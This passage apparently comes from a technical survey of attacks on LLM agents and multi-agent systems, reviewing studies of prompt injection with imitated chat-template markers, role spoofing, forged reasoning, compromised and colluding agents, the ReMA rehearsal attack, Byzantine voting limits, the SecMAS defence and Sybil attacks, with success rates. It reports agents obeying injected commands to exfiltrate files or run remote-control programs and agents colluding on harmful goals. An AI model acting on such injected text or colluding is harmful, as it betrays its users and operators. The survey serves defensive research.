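A carelessly written program can break the first condition. If it formats the whole conversation as text and then converts it to tokens all at once, a typed copy of a marker may become the real one. Edelman and colleagues report that Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared the two on four families of open models and found the attack less effective without the real tokens.

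Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, measured how much an attacker gains by copying a model's message format. Their attacker controls the content of a tool result but sees neither the user's request nor the agent's internal prompts. An ordinary injection is a plain-text instruction after an attention-grabbing opening. ChatInject formats the opening as a system message and the instruction as a user message. A longer version imitates a seven-turn conversation in which a user and an assistant come to agree that the attacker's action is necessary.

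They tested six open-weight models on InjecAgent and on three of AgentDojo's task areas. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out every step of the attacker's task. The averages over the six models were:

| Text in the tool result | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in plain text | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| Instruction with imitated markers | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| Invented conversation in plain text | 7.7% | 20.0% |
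| Invented conversation with imitated markers | 52.3% | 39.0% |

The invented conversation did not help much without the markers, so persuasion alone can't explain the increase. The effect varied a lot between models. On InjecAgent, imitated markers raised the success rate from 0% to 57.3% against GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% against Grok-2. Chang, Jun and Lee suggest that Grok-2 was less affected because its format separates messages only lightly.

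The attack also reduced how many of the user's tasks the agent completed. Kimi-K2 completed 71.5% of its AgentDojo tasks when the injection was plain text, but only 35.0% when it contained imitated markers.

The attacker needs some idea of the model's format. Developers of open-weight models publish their formats, but Chang, Jun and Lee report that the attack also worked on closed models whose formats are secret. Formats from other models worked better the more they resembled the target's. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can combine several formats, so keeping the format secret offers little protection.

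### Newer models

*ChatInject* tested models from 2025 or earlier. Edelman and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, with an attack they call role spoofing. The attacker's text imitates the markers and style of a user's message, so the tool result seems to end and a new user request seems to begin.

A model might refuse such a request because it comes from a tool, or because it would refuse the same request from anyone. To separate the two, they also had the real user ask for the attacker's task, and compared the rates:

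$$R = \frac{P(\text{agent does the task} \mid \text{request injected in a tool result})}{P(\text{agent does the task} \mid \text{request from the user})}.$$

If $R$ is 100%, the tool label gives no protection. For each model, over a hundred random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task were drawn from AgentDojo's office tasks.

| Model | $R$ | Request injected | Request from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
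| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest attack success rates in the table, at 29.7%, but it carried out the same requests about as rarely when they came from the user. The ratio of the two rates, 103.6%, is within the margin of error of 100%, so the label made no measurable difference. The low rate reflects the model's reluctance to carry out many of the requests, whoever made them. An attacker who wants something that a user might plausibly ask for would therefore succeed more often. In a second test, where the attacker's tasks were as ordinary as the user's, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro,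 where it succeeded 72.5% of the time.

These attackers could put any characters they liked into the tool result, but many programs escape tool results, rewriting characters such as line breaks and quotation marks so that they can't be mistaken for formatting. Escaping may stop a particular attack on a particular model, but it isn't a general solution. With AgentDojo's default output format, YAML, the attack no longer worked on Claude Opus 5, but $R$ was still 86.6% for GPT-5.4. With JSON, another common format, $R$ was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5, even though the attacker's line breaks and quotation marks were escaped.

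### What models use instead of the label

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside models to find out whose text they take a passage to be. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. For each token $t$, a probe takes the activity $h_t$ and estimates the probability of each role, such as

$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t).$$

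In ordinary conversations, a message's style matches its role label, because user messages sound like users. A probe trained on such conversations could learn either one. Ye and colleagues therefore put the same passages of ordinary web text into each of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's private reasoning. Only the label differed, so the probe could learn only the label's effect on the model.

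They then moved messages by real users into the tool slot. If the models relied on the label, Userness should have dropped to about zero. It stayed between 76% and 88% in four open-weight models, and the probability of "tool" never exceeded 20%.

The probe's reading also predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues hid one command, to send a private file to an outsider, in web pages with 212 different framings, some of which just stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the lowest-Userness group to 70% in the highest. Framings that raise Userness might also be more persuasive for other reasons, but the relationship held even among framings that claimed the same role.

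Experiments with forged reasoning give stronger evidence that style is a cause. The attacker adds text written the way a model reasons privately before it answers. In a test with an agent that summarised web pages, ordinary injections stole the file in 0–2% of attempts against most models and 26% against gpt-oss-20b. Forged reasoning raised this to 56–70%. In chat tests, where the attacker is the user, Ye and colleagues reworded the forged reasoning to keep its argument but remove the model's characteristic style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked in 60% of cases and plausible ones in 63%.

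Ye and colleagues conclude that a text's style outweighs its label. This is probably too simple for models in general, because their probes covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and other models depend more on imitated markers. Edelman and colleagues tested style and imitated markers separately by asking models whether a snippet came from a tool result. In one version, the tool result contained text that sounded like several speakers but had no imitated markers. In the other, it contained imitated markers around random web text that didn't sound like any particular speaker. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong on the first version but failed on the second, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading style than with imitated markers.

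So why don't models learn the simple rule that always works? Edelman and colleagues give an explanation based on their two-layer network. To find the role of the last message before its reply, the network gives each position $j$ a score and reads the role at the position with the highest one:

$$S_j = \kappa j + \beta\,(n_j + s_j + \eta f_j).$$

Here $n_j$ is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool" and 0 otherwise. $s_j$ and $f_j$ indicate whether a real or an imitated start marker comes just before it. $\kappa j$ gives more weight to recent positions, and $\beta$ sets how much the markers count. Imitated markers have no effect when $\eta = 0$ and count as much as real ones when $\eta = 1$.

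If the training conversations contain no imitated markers, $f_j$ is zero everywhere in them and $\eta$ has no effect on the output, so the safe and unsafe networks fit the training data equally well. A model can therefore do perfectly in training and still be vulnerable, though this doesn't show that training leads to $\eta = 1$.

A small trained model behaved this way. Edelman and colleagues first trained it on text that mostly had no markers but sometimes had plain-text ones, then on conversations with real markers. At that point, misleading style fooled the model but imitated markers did not. They then trained it to resist misleading style, after which imitated markers fooled it. An attack that combined both worked before and after that last step.

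### When the label is not in doubt

In the experiments so far, the attacker pretends to be someone else. Laddha and colleagues tested what happens when nobody pretends, but instructions from different sources contradict each other. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the study's 1,080 scenarios, and the researchers reviewed them. Each scenario had up to five incompatible instructions, such as five ways to write a field name. The instructions came from the operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a note saved in an earlier session. The policy and the configuration file were both in the system message (on gpt-oss, the developer message).

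They tested 14 open-weight models from three families, running the Qwen models with private reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 configurations. Ordinary code scored almost 1.9 million replies. The percentages below count only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions, and the ranges cover the configurations in each family.

| Conflict | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
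| An instruction in the system message, sent first, wins against a later one | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| The later instruction wins, when both come from the user, a tool or a saved note | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |

The Qwen models mostly followed whichever instruction came later. This helps an outside attacker, because a web page nearly always reaches the model after the system prompt. When the gpt-oss models followed an instruction, they mostly chose the system-level one, as they were trained to do. But they often followed none, and counting those replies, the larger model followed the system-level instruction in only 51.0% of cases and the smaller in 34.6%.

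The boundary between user and tool was also weak. Without reasoning, Qwen3-14B followed the user's instruction over the tool's in 52.6% of cases, barely better than chance. The smaller gpt-oss model did so in 77.2% of cases and the larger in 68.6%.

Models do not always follow the later instruction, though. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first one in 72% to 95% of cases, depending on the configuration. A test that puts the system's rule and the attacker's text in one message could therefore give the opposite result from a test that puts them in separate messages.

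Laddha and colleagues also sent an operator's instruction either in the real system message or in a user message that named the operator as its source. When the task was to call a tool or write a file and the instruction came first, models followed it less often in the system message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The system label may not be the cause, because the chat templates put tool descriptions in the system-level message, so moving the instruction also changed its position relative to them. The drop disappeared in formatting tasks, which offered no such tools. When gpt-oss received the instruction last, it followed it in 88% of cases with the real label, compared with 54–63% with the imitation, so the label does have some influence.

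These results measure how models rank harmless instructions, most of them one line long. A model might be more careful with a suspicious request, and closed models may behave differently. But an operator would rarely learn of the problem from the model's reply, because when two sources conflicted, at most 2.9% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged.

### Attempts to fix the labels

The easiest defence is to add a warning or extra structure to the prompt. Chang, Jun and Lee found such defences largely ineffective against ChatInject, especially against its invented conversations. Filters that search for an exact marker can also miss an imitation that differs from the original but still works.

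An operator can also give each instruction an explicit priority. Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions and told the models to follow the one with the lower number. Reasoning made the models considerably better at this. Among replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions, the largest Qwen 3.5 model chose the right one 95.4% of the time with reasoning and 75.7% without. When replies that followed neither instruction also counted as failures, no configuration reached 95%, even with only two priority levels. The numbers are also ordinary text, so an attacker could try to imitate them.

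Training against known attacks seems to protect a model only against the type of attack in the training data. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to identify speakers correctly despite misleading style. The model did very well on new examples of the same kind, but its accuracy rose only to 36.2% on a few kinds of imitated markers, and it remained vulnerable to imitations of Qwen's own format. Training against imitated markers gave no protection against misleading style. Training on both would presumably help more, but the model might still be vulnerable to a third cue.

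Some researchers have changed how the model receives its input, for example by adding a role signal to every token or by feeding each role in as a separate stream. They reported better resistance to prompt injection, but Edelman and colleagues say that these researchers did not test imitated markers.

A more promising approach is to compare the role the model assigns to each piece of text with its true role, which is always available to the program. If the model treats part of a tool result as a user's message, something is wrong. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had written each part. This worked until the attacker added an instruction to answer "tool" if asked. The check then missed most of the attacks, because Gemma 4 31B gave the wrong role for almost none of the injected passages and Qwen3.5-27B for only 25%.

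They had more success with probes like those of Ye and colleagues, trained on whole artificial conversations of random tokens rather than on single messages. These probes separated attacks from clean text almost perfectly, including attacks that the direct question had missed. At false-alarm rates of up to 1%, they caught more attacks than probes trained on real examples of injections. They also need little extra computing. Anthropic already uses probes of another kind to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

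Probes need access to a model's internal activity, so a company that rents a closed model can't add its own. They also detect only text that the model attributes to the wrong author. They can miss the page with a false set-up step for a software library, because it isn't disguised as a user message. The analyst can correctly recognise it as a web page and still believe it and copy the step into the plan.

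### Messages from other agents

Frameworks differ in how they label a message from another agent. In AutoGen's original design, an agent stores messages it receives from other agents as user messages. Other systems let one agent call another as a tool. The called agent receives the request as its task, and the caller receives the answer as tool output.

In the programming team, such a design would give the two agents different authority over each other. If the programmer calls the tester, the programmer's request has a user's authority, while the tester's report has only a tool's. An attacker therefore gains more by getting text into the request than into the report. Teaching models to follow the instruction hierarchy doesn't help, because a model that obeys the text in its user slot is following it. The gap that Peters-Gill and colleagues found between separately protected agents running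 on GPT-5.2 arose in the same way.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) compared three routes for a malicious request to an agent with a tool for running commands. The request was to run a program that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. It came directly from the user, from a document the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document.

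The paper's headline percentages changed greatly between versions. An earlier version tested 17 models. The current one tested 18, with six malicious prompts for each route, and counts a model as vulnerable if any of them worked. Its detailed results also make it possible to work out how often the individual prompts succeeded:

| Route | Vulnerable models, earlier version | Vulnerable models, current version | Successful prompts, current version |
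|---|---|---|---|
| User | 41.2% | 94.4% | 74% |
| Retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% | 58% |
| Another agent | 82.4% | 100% | 81% |

The often-quoted 100% therefore means that every model complied with at least one prompt from another agent, not that every attempt succeeded. Documents were more dangerous than users in the earlier version but less so in the current one. The only finding that holds on all three measures is that requests from other agents work best, and on the last measure they work only slightly better than direct requests.

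The more cautious models differed more by source than the averages show. Llama 4 ran the program for four of the six prompts from another agent, but for none from a user or a document. Claude 4 Sonnet ran it for four of the six from another agent and one of the six from each of the other sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran it for five from another agent, three from a user and none from a document. GPT-4o-mini ran it every time, whatever the source.

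All these models date from July 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer models. Role-spoofing tests on 2026 models show that the models still confuse tool text with user text, but the tests do not compare requests from users, documents and other agents.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than people, but their experiment doesn't isolate trust. The called agent's system prompt said that other agents would invoke it to complete specific operations, which makes such a request look legitimate. The wording also differed. The document included demands to run the command at once, but in the paper's example of an attack through another agent, the first agent passed on only the command. The second agent may have complied because the suspicious wording was gone. Sending the same bare command by all three routes, with the same system prompt, would show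 how much of the difference is due to the sender.

Limiting the called agent's tools had a clearer effect. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three models a tool meant only for checking whether a network address responds. User requests and documents still got the malicious command through by attaching it to the address. In the two-agent version, the called agent took only the address from the message, and the attack failed with all three models. It succeeded with all three when the tool was a file-search program that can also run other commands.

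## What happens when the attacker controls some of the agents?

In Lupinacci and colleagues' tests, agents complied most readily when a request came from another agent, so an attacker gains a lot by controlling one. A compromised agent is one whose outputs the attacker decides. It is still part of the system, with its own task, instructions and perhaps tools, and the other agents are set up to receive its messages.

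*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) describes three ways an attacker can come to control an agent. The system's developer may have taken the agent from a third party that built it to misbehave. Several organisations may run the system together, and a dishonest one controls every agent it contributes. Or the attacker may break into the computer that runs an honest agent.

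Attackers already try to get in through suppliers. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) cites attempts to plant models with hidden backdoors on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The altered release of Cline, a coding agent, used a similar route in February 2026. Whoever held the publishing token could have changed the agent itself for everyone who updated.

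### Genuine messages from a dishonest sender

If the attacker controls the programmer agent, the malicious code reaches the tester in the expected format and with a valid signature, so the tester can detect the attack only by examining the code itself.

This attacker also has options that an intercepting attacker lacks. It can read the agent's instructions and memory, and use the agent's tools and passwords without sending any message. It can send different messages to two other agents. If it controls several agents, it can coordinate them outside the system, where no monitor will detect it. But it cannot alter messages between honest agents, so an attacker that controls the analyst cannot change the tester's report to the programmer.

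Planted text can also steer an agent, but it gives the attacker less control because the agent may ignore the text or behave normally on its next task.

### Byzantine faults and the one-third limit

Engineers have studied since the 1980s how computers can agree when some of them misbehave. A computer with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including lie or send contradictory messages. The name comes from a thought experiment about generals who have to agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. The classical requirement, which *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) takes as its starting point for groups of language models that check the same item, is that a system of $n$ members can tolerate $f$ faulty ones if

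$$n \ge 3f + 1.$$

The group can tolerate fewer than a third of its members being faulty. A member can't wait for all $n$ votes, because the $f$ faulty members may never send theirs, so it has to decide after $n - f$. Two members may decide on different sets of $n - f$ votes, but those sets share at least $2(n-f) - n = n - 2f$ voters. To prevent opposite decisions, at least one of the shared voters must be honest. This requires $n - 2f > f$, or $n > 3f$.

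If two of seven agents are faulty, any two sets of five votes share at least three voters. If three are faulty, two sets of four votes may share only one voter, and if that agent is malicious, it can vote yes in one set and no in the other. Yang and colleagues use three faulty agents out of seven as their example of a group to which the classical guarantee no longer applies.

An attacker who controls a third or more of the agents doesn't automatically win. If a trusted program collects one vote from each of seven agents, four honest agents who agree still outvote three malicious ones. The one-third limit applies when agents must reach agreement among themselves, without a trusted party to count the votes.

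### What language models change

Counting faulty agents makes most sense if their faults are independent. Suppose ten agents vote on a yes-or-no question and two are malicious. The wrong answer needs six votes, so at least four of the eight honest agents have to get it wrong. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, this happens about 0.5% of the time. If all eight run on one model and fail on the same questions, it happens 10% of the time.

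*Semantic Quorum Assurance* therefore measures how often each pair of models fails together on a given kind of task. Unless data justify a lower estimate, it treats this correlation as potentially high for models that belong to one family or share a prompt template or document collection. Models from different families may still have been trained on the same sources. Shared weaknesses also help an attacker, because planted text that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others. A single web page could then make every agent misbehave. Chu notes that the standard model assumes a fixed number of misbehaving agents, while a hostile instruction that spreads between agents can raise that number during a run.

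Free-form messages also make it harder to check whether agents agree. A program can compare the results of honest computers that run the same calculation, because they get the same number, but honest agents that summarise the same contract will write different texts. The judge of whether those texts agree is often another model, which also reads the attacker's text. The attacker could therefore persuade the judge to ignore the other agents' answers, which a traitor in a classical vote cannot do to the program that counts the votes.

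An agent can give a wrong answer without being malicious. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes faulty agents from adversarial ones. Unlike a faulty agent, whose mistakes are unintended, an adversarial agent can choose the mistake that does the most damage. A defence that copes with many faulty agents may therefore fail against a few adversarial ones.

### Compromised agents in TAMAS

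TAMAS, a November 2025 benchmark by Kavathekar and colleagues, includes attacks that compromise one agent or a pair. It has five systems of four agents each, for education, finance, healthcare, law and news. The attacker knows the agents' roles and tools but not their models' internals, and compromises an agent by adding hostile instructions to its system prompt. In some attacks, the agents also receive a malicious tool.

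A "Byzantine" agent in TAMAS gives wrong or nonsensical output. Two "colluding" agents pursue a harmful goal together, and two "contradicting" agents with similar jobs give conflicting information to derail the task. Kavathekar and colleagues ran 50 cases of each attack on ten models, in three arrangements built with AutoGen. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the models.

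| Arrangement | One Byzantine agent | Two colluding agents | Two contradicting agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An orchestrator assigns the work | 20–60% | 2–12% | 4–18% |
| Agents take turns in a fixed order | 26–66% | 6–34% | 16–32% |
| Each agent chooses the next | 28–70% | 0–8% | 4–32% |

The paper's text gives a narrower range for colluding agents, 2–16%, which doesn't match these detailed results. Each rate is also based on only 50 cases, so small differences mean little.

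Attacks using two colluding agents succeeded less often here than attacks using one Byzantine agent, but the two have different goals. A Byzantine agent only has to spoil the work. Collusion counts as a success only if both agents complete their part of the harmful task, and in several cases only one did. The system almost never refused. In most of the failed collusion attempts, the agents tried to carry out the task but didn't manage it, so the low success rates are weak evidence that honest agents resist collusion.

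The method of compromise may also lower the rates, because a model given a hostile system prompt still has to follow it competently, and some of the models were small. An attacker who writes the agent's messages directly doesn't have this problem. The models were GPT-4o and others from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are out of date as a measure of current danger.

### Two malicious agents in a group of ten

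Wang and colleagues assume the attacker fully controls what the malicious agents write. In their systems, a manager agent splits the user's task into subtasks and sends each one to one of four groups of ten agents. The agents in a group have the same role and answer independently. An aggregation rule turns their answers into one solution, and the manager combines the groups' solutions into a final answer. Two agents in one group are malicious, and the manager is honest.

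Wang and colleagues kept TAMAS's five subject areas but replaced its open-ended tasks with 500 new ones that have a correct solution, 100 per area. The agents ran on a random mix of six models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. The attacker wants either any substantially wrong final answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

Their attack, ReMA, rehearses each answer before sending it:

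1. A language model drafts four candidate pairs of answers for the two malicious agents.
2. A stand-in for the manager combines each pair with the honest answers.
3. A critic, also a language model, scores how well the result serves the attacker's goal and explains what went wrong.
4. The attacker keeps the two best pairs and has the first model write four revisions of each.

After 15 rounds, the malicious agents send the best pair they found. That makes 116 rehearsals for one subtask, so a manager that enforced a short deadline would probably limit the attack.

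Wang and colleagues varied whether the attacker knew the honest agents' answers, the aggregation rule and the manager's model. When the attacker knew all three, the success rate reached 1.00 in the worst case. When the attacker knew none of them and the manager's model simply summarised the ten answers, the success rate on news tasks was still 0.61 for untargeted attacks and 0.49 for targeted ones. With a hundred tasks, the margin of error is about ten points either way.

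The results for another rule, DecentLLMs, help to separate the three kinds of knowledge. Under this rule, several evaluator models score every answer and the manager takes the one with the highest score. On legal tasks, ReMA had these success rates:

| What the attacker knows | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 54% | 46% |
| Manager's model | 53% | 48% |
| Honest answers | 50% | 53% |
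| Honest answers and manager's model | 55% | 51% |
| Aggregation rule | 79% | 57% |
| Aggregation rule and honest answers | 78% | 67% |
| Aggregation rule and manager's model | 92% | 84% |
| All three | 94% | 81% |

Knowing the rule helps the attacker most. Knowing the manager's model as well helps a good deal further, but it has no measurable benefit if the attacker doesn't know the rule. Seeing the honest agents' answers hardly helps, presumably because the attacker can generate similar ones.

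But even the attacker who knows "none" of these things is well informed. It imitates honest answers using the same six models and two agent frameworks that produce the real ones. It rehearses against a set of rules that includes the real one, and picks its stand-in managers from the same six models. The attack would be harder against an unfamiliar rule or agents built on other models. In an untargeted attack, the critic also receives the correct solution to the subtask, though Wang and colleagues don't list this as attacker knowledge. A capable model could often work out the solution itself, but having to do so would add another way for the attack to fail.

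An attacker who doesn't know the rule may do better to guess one and practise against it than to practise against several. When the rule was summarisation, practising against a rotation of different rules gave an untargeted success rate of 77%, while practising only against a related rule, which removes suspected prompt injections before summarising, gave 92%.

### A rule that trusts confidence

ReMA also affects how to assess an earlier defence. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposed CP-WBFT, a rule that gives more weight to answers with higher confidence, and reported superior performance with 85.7% of the agents faulty, or six in seven, which is far beyond the classical limit. A rule can only do this if it can recognise the one good answer, and CP-WBFT uses the confidence score to do so.

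One version of CP-WBFT asks each agent to report its own confidence, which a malicious agent can invent. Another uses a trained model to estimate it. Wang and colleagues prepared ReMA against the trained-model version and then used it on the self-reported one. With two malicious agents out of ten, 94% of untargeted attacks succeeded. The attacker knew the honest answers and the manager's model. The two results are compatible because a rule can filter out six wrong agents that are unsure and still fail against two whose wrong answers were prepared in advance.

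### Baselines from another threat model

Wang and colleagues compare ReMA with four older attacks, including AiTM and MAST. Under DecentLLMs, AiTM and MAST had untargeted success rates of only 5% to 15%. These rates are weak evidence of how dangerous the two attacks are in their original settings, because both were designed to rewrite messages between agents and here they were used to write two of ten independent answers.

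The adapted versions of AiTM and MAST also lost some of the originals' strengths. Wang and colleagues describe both as prompting a model for a malicious answer without using feedback, whereas the original AiTM adapts to new messages and the original MAST relies on training. The comparison supports the view that ReMA is the better attack when the attacker controls two answers in a group, but it can't show whether compromising agents is more effective than intercepting their messages.

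### Choosing the answer that most resembles the others

SecMAS, the defence in the same paper, chooses among the $m$ answers by comparing their embeddings instead of asking a model which answer is best. It measures the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to its $m - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ is the largest number of malicious agents the designer expects, and SecMAS selects the answer with the highest score. Wang and colleagues adapted this from a rule that Blanchard and colleagues published in 2017 for machine learning across many computers.

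The rule only compares embeddings, so an instruction to the manager inside an answer has no effect at this step. Two malicious agents can send identical texts, but when $m = 10$ and $f = 2$ each answer needs six neighbours, so at least five of a malicious answer's neighbours must come from honest agents.

The security proof assumes that each honest answer has a similarity greater than $1 - \epsilon$ to the correct one. The rest of the proof has three steps.

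First, any two honest answers must then have a similarity greater than $1 - 4\epsilon$. Every honest answer therefore scores more than $(m-f-2)(1-4\epsilon)$.

Second, a malicious answer has to match that score to win. At most $f - 1$ of its neighbours are malicious, and each can add at most 1 to its score. The other neighbours, at least $m - 2f - 1$ of them, are honest, so the malicious answer has to be very similar to at least one honest answer.

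Third, an answer that is close to an honest answer is also fairly close to the correct one. The winner's similarity to the correct answer, whoever wrote it, is greater than

$$1 - C^2\epsilon, \qquad C = 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{m-f-2}{m-2f-1}}.$$

So a malicious answer can win, but only by resembling the truth. For a group of ten, the guaranteed similarity falls as $f$ or $\epsilon$ grows:

| Malicious agents allowed for ($f$) | $C$ | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | $\epsilon = 0.10$ |
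|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.19 | 0.90 | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 0.87 | 0.36 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.50 |
| 5 | undefined | none | none | none |

At $f = 5$ the expression under the root is negative, so no guarantee exists. The limit is looser than one third because an honest manager sees every answer. Wang and colleagues advise developers who don't know the number of malicious agents to set $f = m/2 - 1$. In a group of ten this gives $f = 4$, which has the weakest guarantee in the table.

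In the experiments, ReMA produced a wrong final answer in only five of 500 tasks, and never the one the attacker wanted, even when the attacker knew everything and had rehearsed against SecMAS. Without an attack, SecMAS's final answers were about as close to the correct solutions as those under the other rules.

### Do honest answers cluster around the truth?

The guarantee needs remarkably similar answers. Wang and colleagues model the spread of honest answers with a constant $\sigma$ and show that the guarantee holds with a probability greater than

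$$1 - m\,e^{-\epsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

Suppose two of ten agents are malicious, and a designer wants 95% confidence that the winner's similarity to the truth is at least 0.5. Then $\epsilon$ can be at most 0.049, which requires a $\sigma$ of about 0.015. Under the model, more than half of the honest answers would then have a similarity to the truth above 0.98.

The measured answers were probably much further from the truth. Wang and colleagues report that honest answers concentrate around a relatively high similarity, but the average utility score they report for final answers without an attack is about 0.89, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.78. If the individual answers were equally far from the truth, $\epsilon$ would be 0.22 and the guarantee at $f = 2$ would be $1 - 10.18 \times 0.22 = -1.24$. No cosine similarity can be below −1, so this guarantee excludes nothing. The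 attack results imply a slightly higher similarity without an attacker, between 0.80 and 0.84, but the guarantee is still below −0.6. Answers to single subtasks may be closer to the truth than final answers, but they would have to be much closer for the guarantee to be useful.

Another of their results suggests that the bound doesn't explain why SecMAS worked. With two malicious agents, the rule became vulnerable when they set $f$ to 1 and held when they set it to 2 or more. Yet the same proof also works at $f = 1$. Each answer then has seven neighbours, and each of the eight honest answers has exactly seven other honest ones to draw on. A malicious answer has at least six honest neighbours, which gives

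$$C = 1 + 2\sqrt{7/6} \approx 3.16,$$

slightly better than the 3.19 at $f = 2$. If the answers had been similar enough for the bound to protect the system, both settings should have held.

Honest answers did cluster in a looser sense, because without an attack the judge, a GPT-5.6 model, found no substantially wrong final answer in any of the 500 tasks under SecMAS. The distance from the reference solutions must therefore come mostly from wording and detail. This also means the tasks were easy for these agents. GPT-5.6 wrote the tasks and their solutions, Claude Opus 5 checked the solutions, and Wang and colleagues discarded any that failed.

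Harder questions would test the defence better. Suppose four of the eight honest agents misread a contract in the same way and the other four read it correctly. If two malicious agents give the same wrong answer as the first four, there are six wrong answers and four right ones, and SecMAS will probably choose a wrong one. If all eight honest agents make the same mistake, the rule picks the wrong answer even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail, and that stronger attacks may succeed, when honest answers vary a lot in quality.

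High similarity doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. MAST kept altered messages above a similarity of 0.92 to the originals and could still reverse their conclusions, although it measured similarity with its own embedding model. The guaranteed similarity at $f=2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$ is only 0.90. ReMA's critic gave higher scores to answers that were further from the truth, which steers the search away from small, decisive changes such as a wrong dose or date. An attacker who looked for those changes might do better against SecMAS.

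The defence also has a practical drawback, because it needs several agents for every role. When a group had only one agent and that agent was malicious, ReMA always succeeded. The programming team and the systems in TAMAS have only one agent in each role. To protect against one malicious programmer, the team's owner would have to run at least four programmers, since $m - 2f - 1$ must be positive. Choosing among answers also doesn't help once a malicious agent has used its tools. A programmer with the company's passwords can copy the customer's files before anyone compares its code with the others'.

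### Attackers who can add agents

Every limit so far depends on a count of agents. If anyone can join a group, the attacker can change the count by registering many agents under different names, which security engineers call a Sybil attack.

Suppose a group has eight honest agents and the attacker adds $s$ more. The classical one-third condition fails at $s = 4$, because four in twelve is exactly a third. A majority vote in which all the honest agents agree fails at $s = 8$, with a tie. For SecMAS with $m = 8 + s$ and $f = s$, the number under the fraction in the formula is

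$$m - 2f - 1 = 7 - s,$$

so the guarantee lasts up to six added agents, and only if the operator raises $f$ as they arrive. If the operator leaves $f$ at 2, the stated guarantee covers only two. When a new identity costs almost nothing, the difference between two, six and eight is a matter of minutes.

The danger is greatest when agents from different organisations form temporary teams. Ko and colleagues note that such teams may include unvetted agents and often have no common authority to confirm agents' identities. Giving each organisation one vote would stop one company from gaining extra votes by registering a hundred agents. But Ko and colleagues also warn that colluding agents may represent enough organisations to outvote the honest ones.

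The same problem arises inside one company when agents can create other agents. If a compromised agent can start ten helpers and each helper gets a vote, the attacker goes from one vote to eleven without breaking into anything else. The rule for who counts as an agent therefore has to cover helpers, for example by making them share their creator's vote.

An attacker may not need an extra agent if the system accepts claims of identity in plain text. In TAMAS's impersonation attack, a malicious user adds a sentence attributing the request to someone in authority, such as an administrator. When each agent chose the next, this succeeded 82% of the time on average across the ten models. Signatures help here only if the program requires one before acting on such a claim.

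## How much do knowledge and repeated attempts add?

Wang, Chen and Gong found that an attacker who controls two agents in ten gains most from knowing the aggregation rule. Studies of prompt injection vary other kinds of knowledge, and most also let the attacker try many times. In some of these experiments, an attack that had almost never worked ends up working almost always, while in others 600 attempts hardly improve on the first.

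### Levels of access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels of access to a model. A white-box attacker has the weights, sees the model's internal values and can compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. The two black-box levels differ in whether the attacker sees the probability the model assigned to each possible next token or only the finished text.

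Probabilities help an attacker because they show which failed attempts came closer to working. If a new wording raises the chance of the desired reply from 0.1% to 3%, an attacker who sees only the finished text will probably see a refusal both times.

An attacker may know the user's request, the defence or the system's topology, with or without the model's weights. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) distinguishes an attacker who knows the user's exact request from one who has to write a single text that works for many requests.

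### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak because many people have to use them, and replacing a design takes far longer than changing a key.

Researchers publish their defences for agents, so an attacker can read the papers and often run the code. If a defence is tested against an attacker who doesn't know how it works, the result depends partly on the defence staying secret. Nasr and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power.

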